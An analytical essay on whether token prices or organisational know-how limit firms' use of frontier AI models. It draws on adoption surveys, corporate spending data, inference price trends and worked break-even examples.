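# Is cost or know-how the binding constraint on deploying frontier AI models?

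## What firms buy, what they must build, and how many have done it

General-purpose AI models take in text, images or computer code and produce more of it on request. Businesses began to pay for them in large numbers after OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT in late 2022. Frontier models are the most capable ones on sale at a given time. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's Astra and the Opus and Fable models from its rival Anthropic. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, while a few use it heavily. One explanation is that the models cost too much for most of the work firms might give them. A competing explanation is that most firms have not yet learned how to use them, in which case a lower price would change little.

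Customers pay for inference, which means running a trained model to produce an output. Suppliers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word letter is roughly 1,000 tokens. They charge for the tokens a customer sends, including attached documents, and for the tokens the model produces. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through many steps. For example, it might search a folder, open a file, run a program, read the error message and try again. Each step requires another round of inference, and the model usually has to process the record of the earlier steps again, so an agent can use many times as many tokens as a single answer.

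Firms buy inference in three ways. With a seat subscription, they pay a flat monthly fee for each employee to use a chat window or coding tool, up to some limit. With a metered API (application programming interface), the firm's own software sends requests to the model and the firm pays by the token. A good deal of AI also comes inside other software, such as an accounting package or a help-desk program, whose maker pays for the tokens and recovers the cost in its own price. Only API customers pay for tokens directly, so the distinction matters for any argument about cost. An employee with a seat can ask another question within the usage limit at no extra charge, and the buyer of an accounting package may not know that it includes a model.

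### One deployment, step by step

Suppose a wholesaler of plumbing parts wants a model to draft replies to customers' e-mails, which four clerks now answer by hand.

The manager has to choose a task that comes up often and is easy to check, such as answering questions about delivery dates rather than settling a dispute over a faulty boiler. Choosing it takes hours from somebody who knows the work, and the model supplier earns nothing from it. The model comes without the firm's order data, so a programmer must connect it to the order system and the stock list, and someone must decide which records it may see. If only the longest-serving clerk knows the returns policy, that clerk has to write it down. The firm pays its own staff or a consultant for all of this.

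The supplier first earns income during testing, when the programmer runs several hundred old e-mails through the model over the API and the clerks mark the draft replies. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) advises firms to track the quality of completed work, elapsed time, human review, error rates and full operating cost, and to compare the results with those of the old process under similar conditions. The wholesaler can make this comparison only if it knows how long a reply takes today and how often a clerk gets one wrong.

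Then the manager sets up review. At first a clerk approves every draft, and later perhaps only those that promise a refund. The firm pays for the clerk's time and for any mistake that slips through. Last, the manager changes who does what, a step no supplier sells. If a reply now takes a quarter of the time, the firm gains only when the clerks move to other work or the same four people serve more customers.

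Once the system is running, the supplier earns a small amount on every e-mail. If the wholesaler handles 500 e-mails a day at 10,000 tokens each, mostly order records and policy text sent with the question, it uses 5 million tokens a day. Ramp (2026), an American company that issues corporate cards and handles bill payments for businesses, found that a sample of its customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic an average of $0.56 per million tokens in the week ending 23 October 2026. At that price, the wholesaler would pay $2.80 a day. The sample's mix of models and tasks surely differs from the wholesaler's, but even at ten times the price the bill would be $28 a day, about the cost of an hour of a clerk's time. For a programmer who keeps coding agents running all day, tokens can instead be a large expense, costing thousands of dollars a month.

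The rest of the example is know-how, meaning what an organisation must learn and rearrange before a model is useful. Know-how covers choosing tasks, supplying context, checking output and redesigning work.

### How many firms use AI

Statisticians have measured the breadth of AI uptake (how many firms use it) far better than its depth (how much of their work those firms do with it).

In the United States, the main source on AI use by firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Between November 2025 and early 2026, the Bureau added a detailed AI supplement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when each firm was weighted by its employment. The second figure is higher because large firms use AI more and employ most people. *Monitoring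 AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms and have 56% of the jobs. About 117,000 businesses answered the supplement, a response rate of around 10%, so the result depends on the firms that didn't answer being similar to those that did.

Older American figures are far lower, mostly because of how the Census Bureau worded its survey question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Bureau notes reproduced in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* show that some respondents answered no even though they used AI for hiring or accounting, and others did not think of their business as producing anything. When the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", the measured rate immediately rose from about 10% to 17%,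 according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). That increase reflects the new wording, not growth in adoption.

AI use has grown under the new wording. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied, 2026), a consultancy's tabulation of the Bureau's releases, puts the national rate at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. The Bureau then reworded the question again, because an executive order now requires it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The two readings since then are 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have confused few people. Willison's chart of six-survey averages shows that just before the change, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine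 employees and 23.3% of the smallest firms.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20.0% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that more than 60% of firms in information and communication used AI, compared with generally fewer than 12% in construction, transport and hospitality. National rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

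National statistics offices have since reported steep rises in the share of firms using AI for 2026. Germany's share rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Finland's rose 17 points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Even in Latvia, near the low end, the share rose 6.3 points to 18.5%, and Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) puts it at 62.9% for large firms and 15.3% for small ones.

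The American 18% and the European 20% are not directly comparable. European statisticians show each firm a list of eight technologies and ask whether it uses any of them for any purpose, which helps more firms remember a use than one general question does. Based on the European pattern of answers, the St. Louis Fed economists estimated that about 34% of American firms would have counted as users in early 2025. They acknowledge that the Census Bureau's broader question then produced only half that rate, and that differences in survey design may explain only part of the gap.

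### How much they use it

Most firms that use AI use it for only a few purposes. Among the firms that Bonney and colleagues counted as users, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, which produces text or images, 65% used it for three or fewer tasks. Writing and editing were by far the most common.

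Time spent gives a similar impression. About 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week, according to survey results that Allen compiled. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Executives are probably not the heaviest users, and hours are a poor measure of an agent that works while its user does something else. Still, businesses' AI use follows the working week. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, found that Sundays accounted for 6.3% of businesses' weekly token use in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's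 share of ordinary card purchases. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the use.

These surveys all measure AI use too broadly to show how many firms use frontier models. The Census Bureau long gave machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a firm could truthfully report using AI without ever having used a frontier model. Payment records are a better measure of frontier model use.

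### Who spends what

Ramp sees what its customers pay to AI companies and calculates each firm's spending per employee. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that in June 2026 the median firm spent $11.38 per employee a month, about the price of one seat on a business chat subscription. The top 1% of firms spent $7,449. The September figures come from Ramp's index, and the October figures come from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

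| AI spending per employee per month | Median firm | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 1% as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | $11.38 | $611 | $7,449 | about 650 |
| September 2026 | $15.70 | $813 | $9,568 | about 610 |
| October 2026 | $16.32 | $801 | $10,200 | about 625 |

These figures exclude firms that pay nothing, which made up 43% of Ramp's customers in October. The figures for the top groups are medians within each group, so a few extreme firms cannot account for them. Frontier models in the Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra lines received 69.5% of token spending in October. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department.

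Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. In October 56.8% of them paid for AI, more than twice the share of firms that told the Census Bureau they used it at all. Size does not explain the difference, since half of Ramp's small businesses were paying in September. Firms that choose newer, software-based ways to manage spending may be quicker to buy other software too, and the top 1% consists largely of technology, finance and technical-service companies with venture capital behind them. Ramp's data also exaggerate the gap in AI use between the highest and lowest spenders. They include payments for rented AI chips and computing infrastructure, according to TechInformed (2026). A ten-person start-up that sells an AI product and runs its customers' requests through a model will therefore show an enormous bill per employee, although much of that bill is closer to raw material than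 to a tool for its own staff. The data also miss free tools and AI built into other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out, so some firms with tiny bills use more AI than they appear to.

A survey with a different sample also finds that spending is lopsided. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked American executives in March 2026 for their firms' total spending on AI, including hardware, training and IT staff. More than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee over the year, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. That fourteen-fold gap is much smaller than Ramp's, but it compares the median only with the bottom of the top tenth. Some firms gave far higher figures, and capping the highest 1% of answers lowered average spending per employee from $3,108 to $2,068.

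The exact multiple is uncertain, but spending is clearly lopsided. This is puzzling because list prices are much the same for everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs, and a ten-person firm can call the same models over the API as a bank can. Big customers negotiate discounts, but a discount could not create a 600-to-one gap in spending, and if heavy users pay less per token, the gap in tokens is even wider. Prices have also been falling for everyone, yet the median firm stayed about as far behind the top 1% between June and October.

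If cost is the binding constraint, the heavy users are the firms whose work is valuable enough to justify today's prices, and other firms would use far more AI if it were cheaper. If the constraint is know-how, halving the price would increase other firms' use only a little, because they haven't learned to choose, connect and check models and reorganise their work, as the heavy users have.

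## What it means for a constraint to bind

A constraint binds when loosening it, with everything else fixed, would raise uptake. If lowering cost and improving know-how would each raise uptake, the binding constraint is the one whose loosening would raise it more. Showing that tokens are expensive or that skills are scarce proves little, because every firm that uses a model pays for tokens in some form and could learn to use the model better.

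Economists use the same idea to set priorities for poor countries. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) give each distortion in an economy a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much welfare would rise if the government slightly reduced that distortion alone. A large distortion can have a tiny multiplier. A country might tax foreign borrowing heavily and gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax because businesses there see too little worth investing in. Easing one distortion can also make another more or less harmful. These interactions are so hard to work out for a whole economy that Hausmann and colleagues advise reformers to judge reforms by their direct effects. The interaction between cost and know-how is easier to work out because there are only two constraints, and it matters a good deal.

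Uptake also differs from welfare because a firm either deploys a model on a task or doesn't. A small price cut therefore changes nothing at most firms and a lot at the few that were close to deploying. Measuring how tightly a limit binds means counting the firms that would start deploying if it were eased, and the amount of work involved.

### One firm's decision

A firm gains from deploying a model on a task if

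**cases per year × (success rate × value of a success − failure rate × cost of an error − review − inference) > yearly cost of integration**

Everything inside the brackets is an amount per case. Price affects only the cost of inference. Know-how affects the success rate, the cost of review and the cost of integration, which covers connecting the model to the firm's systems, training staff and rearranging their work. The model's ability also limits the success rate.

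*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar rule in a model of the labour market. A producer gives a task to AI when computing (including retries) plus human review and correction costs less than having a person do the work. Suppose the task takes a person one hour at wage w, the AI version needs v hours of review and correction, and computing costs p per unit. The task is then worth automating only if the computing it needs is below a cutoff proportional to (1 − v) × w / p. Halving the price of computing doubles the cutoff. But as v approaches one, the cutoff falls to zero at any price, because even free computing saves nothing if reviewing and correcting the work takes as long as doing it. The main version of the model assumes that the firm's systems are already in place. Esposito and Zhang note that the firm would otherwise have to recover a fixed integration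 investment from its savings.

The success rate depends on the firm as well as the model. *READY or Not* (2026) defines both success and operating cost for an agent under a particular oversight policy, and counts human review in the cost. Two firms can call the same model at the same price and get quite different success rates, perhaps because one sends the returns policy with the customer's question and the other doesn't.

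Failures need their own term because the losses they cause vary so much between tasks. For each task, *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) deducts the time taken, the friction of using the tool, and the chance of failure multiplied by the resulting loss. In the rule above, raising the success rate by one percentage point is worth one per cent of the combined value of a success and loss from an error, so know-how is worth most where errors cause large losses.

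The cost of an error also determines how much review a firm should pay for. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives that checking an output is worth the cost if the output's probability of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after the check, c is the cost of checking and L is the loss from an error. Suppose the reviewer catches every error and a check costs $1. If an error costs $3, checking is worth it only when the model is right less than 67% of the time. If an error costs $50, the threshold rises to 98%. A firm can use this condition only if it knows how often the model is right on the firm's work, and finding that out is part of know-how.

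A small experiment suggests how much checking a firm can avoid by learning to check well. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six kinds of document work from regulated finance through four models. When the models simply did the task, people had to check all of the output, because nothing showed them which answers were doubtful. When Ahuja told the models to cite their sources and state their confidence, people had to check only 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 set-ups. Accuracy fell from 96.2% to 94.8%, so the reduction in checking came from knowing where to look. Having the models re-read their own work used more computing, took more than twice as long as simply doing the task, and reduced checking only a little further, to 44%.

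Ahuja is an independent researcher working alone. The 100% figure partly reflects the study's design, because reviewers could use only the tool's stated confidence to decide which answers to skip. The models made no errors when copying fixed fields from documents, so a firm that had learned this might skip checking those fields anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has 100,000 cases a year. Each success is worth $4, and each error costs $3. Each case also costs $1 to review and $0.40 in inference. At the average price Ramp's customers paid in October, $0.40 buys about 700,000 tokens, so these are agent jobs, much longer than the plumbing wholesaler's e-mails. The model succeeds on half the cases without know-how and on 90% with it, but the know-how costs $200,000 a year.

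| | Success rate | Inference per case | Margin per case | Know-how per year | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | $0.40 | −$0.90 | none | −$90,000 |
| Inference 90% cheaper | 50% | $0.04 | −$0.54 | none | −$54,000 |
| Know-how only | 90% | $0.40 | $1.90 | $200,000 | −$10,000 |
| Both | 90% | $0.04 | $2.26 | $200,000 | +$26,000 |

At the start, the firm earns an average of $2.00 per case from successes, loses $1.50 to errors and spends $1.40 on review and inference. After the price cut it would still lose $54,000 a year, so it doesn't deploy. Even with free inference it would lose $50,000 a year. To break even on each case, before paying for know-how, the firm needs a success rate of 63% at the old price and 57% with free inference. Free inference therefore lowers the required success rate by six percentage points, while know-how raises the firm's actual rate by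 40 points.

Know-how alone isn't enough either, since the firm would still be $10,000 short. The firm deploys only if both limits change. By the strict definition, neither limit binds on its own at this firm, because loosening either one in this way leaves uptake at zero.

Price cuts and know-how are complements here, meaning that each makes the other more useful, because the firm can choose not to deploy. The price cut would improve the project's yearly result by $36,000 with or without know-how, since the number of cases stays the same. Without know-how, the project would still lose money after the cut, so the firm doesn't deploy and gains nothing. If the firm has know-how, the cut turns a project it would reject into one it would accept.

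Now suppose many firms have this kind of work and can all get know-how for $200,000 a year. At the old price, a firm needs about 105,000 cases a year to cover that cost. After the 90% cut, it needs about 88,500, so the cut makes deployment newly worthwhile only for firms between those two volumes. Halving the cost of know-how at the old price would make deployment worthwhile for every firm with more than about 53,000 cases. The price cut has less effect because inference is the smaller expense. The firm with 100,000 cases would spend only $40,000 on it at the old price.

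These results depend on the example's numbers. The example understates the importance of know-how in one respect, because it fixes the cost of review at $1 a case. If the firm could halve its checking, as Ahuja did, without letting more errors through, it would save about $50,000 a year, which is more than its whole inference bill.

### When price binds instead

A firm that has already paid for its know-how might run long agent jobs at $2.00 of inference a case. The know-how spending no longer affects the decision. With a 90% success rate and the other figures unchanged, the firm earns $0.30 a case. A 90% cut in the inference price raises that to $2.10. On 100,000 cases a year, the gain rises from $30,000 to $210,000.

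The cut would also change which jobs the firm gives to the model. At $2.00 a case, a successful job has to be worth at least $3.67 to justify running it, compared with $1.67 at $0.20 a case. If the firm has plenty of jobs worth between $1.67 and $3.67, price is its binding constraint, because the cut could increase its use several times over without anybody learning anything new.

The binding constraint differs by firm, and within a firm it can change over time or vary between tasks. A firm may be unable to start because it lacks know-how, and then be limited by price in how much it does. Its programmers may use up their token budget on agents that work well, while its claims department has hardly touched its budget because nobody has worked out how to check a drafted decision.

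Danish data support the idea that starting to use AI and expanding its use depend on different things. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) linked surveys of firms in 2023 and 2024 to official registers of their staff and accounts. Firms with more university graduates in science and engineering were likelier to adopt core AI technologies such as machine learning. Among adopters, though, the make-up of the workforce was a much weaker predictor of how many technologies they used. Firm size and digital maturity predicted both adoption and the number of technologies used. These are correlations, and the number of technologies is a poor proxy for the volume of tokens, so the study cannot show that price becomes the binding constraint once a firm has started.

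### Is know-how just another cost?

In the example, know-how is valued at $200,000 a year, so one could object that the dispute is only between two kinds of cost. On this view, a firm that lacks know-how is a firm for which AI is too expensive once all costs are counted.

Management scholars had a version of this argument in 1989. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argued that firms have to build some assets over time, such as a reputation for quality or the trust of customers, because no market sells them. Barney (1989), in *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, replied that one can still analyse the cost of accumulating such assets. Even researchers who study why knowledge is hard to move measure the difficulty in money. von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defines information's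 stickiness as the extra spending needed to get it to the person who needs it in a usable form. He cites a study of 26 international technology transfers in which moving the know-how accounted for 2% to 59% of the project's cost, averaging 19%.

The objection is right in accounting terms. If the firm could order know-how for $200,000 as easily as it orders printer paper, the price cut would be enough by itself. The project would now earn $26,000 with know-how, so the manager would order it and deploy. A cut of a little over a quarter, to just below $0.30 a case, would be enough. The firm in the table's second row does not deploy only because the row holds know-how fixed. The dispute is therefore largely about how quickly a firm can get know-how once the price makes it worth having.

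A firm often cannot buy know-how quickly. Dierickx and Cool compare such an asset to the water in a bathtub. The firm can change its spending at once, like turning a tap, but the asset takes time to build up, like the water level. Spending on research at a steady rate for two years also generally adds more to a firm's knowledge than spending at twice that rate for one year. Dierickx and Cool call this "time compression diseconomies", and they note that not every asset has them. Know-how about AI probably does, at least in part. Clerks have to see many of a model's mistakes before they know which replies to check, and some kinds of mistake turn up only at the end of the financial year. Firms also lose know-how when people leave, and a new model may fail in new ways, which is a reason to treat know-how as a yearly cost.

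Some know-how is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully put it into words. Von Hippel takes the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that skilled people follow rules they don't know they are following. Swimmers, for example, stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, and most don't know they do this. The wholesaler's longest-serving clerk may likewise know which customers to refund without an argument but be unable to write down the rule. A bigger budget buys more of the clerk's time but may not get the rule written down.

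Much of the rest is specific to the firm. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, studied the switch from mainframes to networks of smaller computers at more than 12,000 large American computing sites between 1989 and 1994. The switch was slower than technologists had expected because users had to invent a good deal themselves to make the new machines useful, which Bresnahan and Greenstein call co-invention. Co-invention was more expensive for complex or unusual applications, and the software tools on the market could not easily reduce that cost. Hardware, the part that was getting cheaper fastest, had historically taken only a fifth to a quarter of a typical computer centre's budget.

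If OpenAI cuts the price of a token by 90%, know-how doesn't get cheaper, because clerks and programmers still earn the same wages. In the worked example, inference makes up 12% of the firm's combined spending on know-how, review and inference. After the cut it makes up about 1%, so another 90% cut would save the firm very little unless it used the model far more.

The objection still holds for the know-how that other companies can package and sell. Attewell (1992), in *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning*, found that service bureaus, consultants and simpler products gradually lowered the knowledge barriers to business computing. Firms typically bought computing as a service first and brought it in-house later. Accounting software with a built-in model works in much the same way, because its maker chooses the task, writes the instructions and tests the output once for all customers.

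Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated how much this kind of sharing matters for computer vision (software that interprets images). If each firm has to develop its own system, automation makes economic sense for tasks that account for only about 11% of the pay for vision work. The share rises sharply if one system serves every firm with the same task. The fixed costs in their estimate are mostly those of training a model to the required accuracy. A firm that buys a general-purpose model avoids much of that expense, so the 11% figure doesn't apply to frontier models, but spreading a fixed cost over many users is still an advantage.

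Outsiders have more trouble selling know-how that depends on how a particular firm works. Von Hippel describes a study of three American contract research companies between 1900 and 1940. Most of their projects needed little knowledge specific to the client, presumably because clients kept the other projects in their own laboratories. A consultant today can teach a claims department how to test a model, but the department has to supply the cases and decide what counts as a good answer.

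Some know-how can be passed on as plain information. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, some of which were told how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest. Since the experiment changed what firms knew but not token prices, it is close to a direct test of loosening the know-how constraint alone. The result supports both sides of the argument, because lack of know-how was holding these firms back, but some of what they lacked was easy to supply. The same information might help an insurer less, since start-ups have few old systems and habits to change.

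Know-how costs money, but it makes sense to keep it separate from price because the two costs respond to different things. A firm can pay a lower token price the day it appears.

### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | If price binds | If know-how binds |
|---|---|---|
| Price cuts | Non-users and light users take up more AI soon after a cut | Non-users barely respond at first, and most of the extra use comes from firms that already use AI well |
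| Surveys | Firms name the charges for models and say they have more work ready for them | Firms name skills and data, or don't know where AI would help |
| Differences between firms | Firms with similar work and the same prices use similar amounts | Such firms differ widely for years, and those with better data, software and training use more |

Total token use is a poor guide to whether cost or know-how is the binding constraint. Because spending is so concentrated, a price cut could double total use without changing how much most firms use. An estimate of price elasticity (the percentage change in use for a one per cent change in price) based on total use therefore mainly describes heavy users. If a price cut persuades a firm to start learning how to use the models, and the learning takes a year, anyone who looks only at the next quarter will also wrongly conclude that the cut had no effect.

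Comparing how much firms use AI for cheap and expensive tasks also gives limited evidence about whether cost binds. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that businesses using Anthropic's models through the API used them more for tasks that cost more. Computing and mathematical tasks dominated use, although they cost over 50% more than sales tasks. The report concludes that cost plays an "immaterial role" in what businesses choose to do. This is an overstatement, because firms weigh the cost of inference against the value of the result, and expensive tasks may be worth more. The comparison also leaves out firms that had not started using the API, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it sells the tokens. A better test would change the price of the same task and measure how firms respond.

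Survey answers need interpretation before they can show which constraint binds. A manager who ticks "too expensive" may be thinking of what the supplier charges, or of the programmers and training needed to use the model. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the cost concerns in the European Union's business survey include the financing of complementary investment, which banks are reluctant to accept as collateral. Conversely, a firm that has never learned what a model could do for it may answer that AI is of no use to its business.

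Differences between firms so far fit the know-how explanation, but the evidence is only correlational. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that public companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, in 2024 and 2025 if they had built up more organisational capital, research and software by 2021. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) concludes that earlier organisational investment helps determine whether a firm can deploy generative AI, though it measures adoption by what firms ask for in job advertisements and so misses staff who simply start using a tool. Adoption cannot have caused these investments, because they came first. But companies that had invested heavily by 2021 may also have more valuable work to give a model, in which case the price explanation would predict the same pattern.

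Bresnahan and Greenstein addressed a similar problem by looking at which sites switched from mainframes first. Sites with complex applications were the least happy with their mainframes and seemed to have the most to gain from replacing them. Those sites should have moved early if the expected benefit determined the timing, and late if co-invention was the obstacle. The evidence favoured co-invention. The comparable firms for AI are those with a lot of suitable work but badly kept records. They should be among the first to respond to a price cut if price binds, and among the last if know-how does.

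## The price of a token, of an ability and of a finished task

A test of how firms respond to price cuts needs a measure of how far prices have fallen, and that depends on which price is used. The effective price is what buyers pay per million tokens after discounts, averaged over the models they choose. For Ramp's customers, it fell by about half between March and October 2026. The quality-adjusted price is the lowest price at which a firm can buy a fixed level of ability. For the ability of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, it fell about a thousandfold in two years. Neither price reflects how many tokens a job needs or how much staff time goes into it. The cost per finished task includes both, because it is the total cost of tokens, retries, human review and errors, divided by the number of tasks completed acceptably.

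### What buyers pay for a token

Each model has several list prices. Suppliers usually charge five or six times as much for output (the tokens a model writes) as for input (the tokens it reads). They charge least for cached input, which is text at the start of a request that the supplier has recently processed, such as the earlier steps of an agent's job. The supplier can reuse stored results instead of computing them again, and typically charges 5% or 10% of the normal input price. Faster service also costs more. On Google Cloud's price list for December 2026, a million input tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's leading models, cost $4 at standard speed, $2 if the work could wait and $7.20 with priority.

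List prices moved little in 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models. It found that closed models, which customers can use only on terms set by their makers, changed price in 1.8% of weekly observations. A new version usually cost about as much as the one before.

In 2026 suppliers changed prices often and by large amounts. Woolf (2026) compiled most of the changes below in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. The November figures come from Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices, and the December figures come from Google Cloud.

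| 2026 | Change | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 → $0.20 | $0.10 → $0.02 | $6.00 → $1.20 |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | $4.00 → $2.00 | $0.40 → $0.10 | $20 → $10 |
| September | Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | $5.00 → $4.00 | $0.50 → $0.20 | $25 → $20 |
| November | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 → $8.00 | $1.00 → $0.40 | $50 → $40 |
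| December | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $2.00 → $4.00 | $0.10 → $0.20 | $10 → $20 |

OpenAI soon cut the price of Luna, its small, cheap model, again. GPT-6 Luna, released in September, cost a tenth of the June price for input and a twelfth for output. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) confirmed that Google's increase took effect on 1 December. Google had labelled the lower prices introductory and published the date of the increase in advance, so the change ended a discount. But a firm that built a product on Carbon in November still pays twice as much for the model in December.

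Suppliers can also change what they charge without changing the list price, by dividing text into tokens differently. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it cut the input price from $3 to $2 per million tokens. Willison found that the new model split the same English document into 42% more tokens than its predecessor, so the input cost for that document fell by about 5% instead of a third. A file of Python code produced 27% more tokens, so its input cost fell by about 15%.

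The effective price depends on what customers buy as well as on the price list. Suppose a firm sends half its tokens to a model that costs $2 per million and half to one that costs $0.40, for an average of $1.20. If it cuts the expensive model's share to a quarter, the average falls by a third, to $0.80, although neither supplier has changed its prices. More use of caching has a similar effect.

Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter in 2025 stayed around $1 per million input tokens and moved between about $2 and $4 for output. Older models had become much cheaper, but customers offset this by moving to better ones. On an index combining several tests of ability, the score of the model used for the median token rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year.

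YipitData, which sells market data to investors, estimates in *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) that the effective price fell 39% between July and December 2025, including 44% on OpenRouter. Caching probably explains much of the gap between this estimate and the flat average reported by Demirer and colleagues. They could not observe caching discounts, whereas YipitData counts caching among the main causes of the fall. The flat average therefore probably overstates what customers paid by the end of 2025.

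Prices for business customers changed little in early 2026. YipitData puts the fall at 6% from January to May, with almost none among large firms that bought models through cloud providers. Prices fell more sharply later in the year. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the effective price fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. The late-October average was $0.56, 51% below the peak, and on 11 November Kharazian reported a 21% fall over the previous month.

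Kharazian attributes the fall mainly to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, but Ramp's customers were also moving to cheaper models. The frontier share of their tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September. The 51% fall is therefore a poor measure of how much cheaper any particular model became. It could overstate the price cuts because some customers switched to cheaper models, or understate the improvement in value because those models were better than the ones they replaced.

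Trading down had a much larger effect on OpenRouter, where customers can switch models by changing a line of text. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November. Over roughly the same period, the share of tokens going to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rose from 31% to 78%. Few of Ramp's customers use such models, and Ramp's data are the better guide to ordinary firms.

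### What a fixed level of ability costs

To measure the quality-adjusted price, Demirer and colleagues grouped models by their score on the ability index and tracked the cheapest model in each group. The lowest price for GPT-4's level of ability fell about a thousandfold in two years, halving roughly every ten weeks. The lowest price for the level of OpenAI's o1, a later and more capable model, fell at least as fast.

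Epoch AI, a research group, found similar declines on individual tests. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), it estimated that the price of achieving a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. For GPT-4's score on a set of doctoral-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year. A thousandfold fall in two years is about 32-fold a year, which is within Epoch's range.

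Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found much slower declines by fitting exponential curves to 62 launch prices and price changes between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, while flagship prices showed no steady fall. The curves fit poorly, since time accounts for only 19% of the variation in economy prices, 31% in mid-range prices and 3% in flagship prices.

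The difference comes mostly from what Du measured. Du sorted models largely by price, with flagships costing more than $5 per million input tokens and economy models less than $0.50. When a later model matches an old $30 flagship for $0.30, Du counts it as an economy model, so neither price curve shows the fall. Du's half-lives therefore describe how suppliers' prices change within each class of product. The lack of a trend for flagships shows that a firm that always wants the best model has had no steady fall in price. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in early 2023, GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 in early 2026, and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $10 that June.

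The thousandfold figure is based on the cheapest model with a given test score, but customers often decline to buy that model. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with the same score but handled less than 30% of tokens for most of 2025. Either the tests miss something that customers need, or customers also care about privacy, support and reputation.

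A firm saves money as the quality-adjusted price falls if its task needs only a fixed level of ability. Translation on OpenRouter was such a task in late 2025, when customers used fairly weak models for it and paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens. The plumbing wholesaler's delivery-date e-mails are probably similar. A programmer who gives agents harder jobs each time a better model comes out saves little from the falling price.

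### Why prices fell

Suppliers can lower the price of a token by using better chips, software that keeps the chips busier, or models that need less computing. They can also lower it by accepting a smaller profit. The difference matters to a firm that plans several years ahead, because efficiency gains last but a supplier can raise its margin again.

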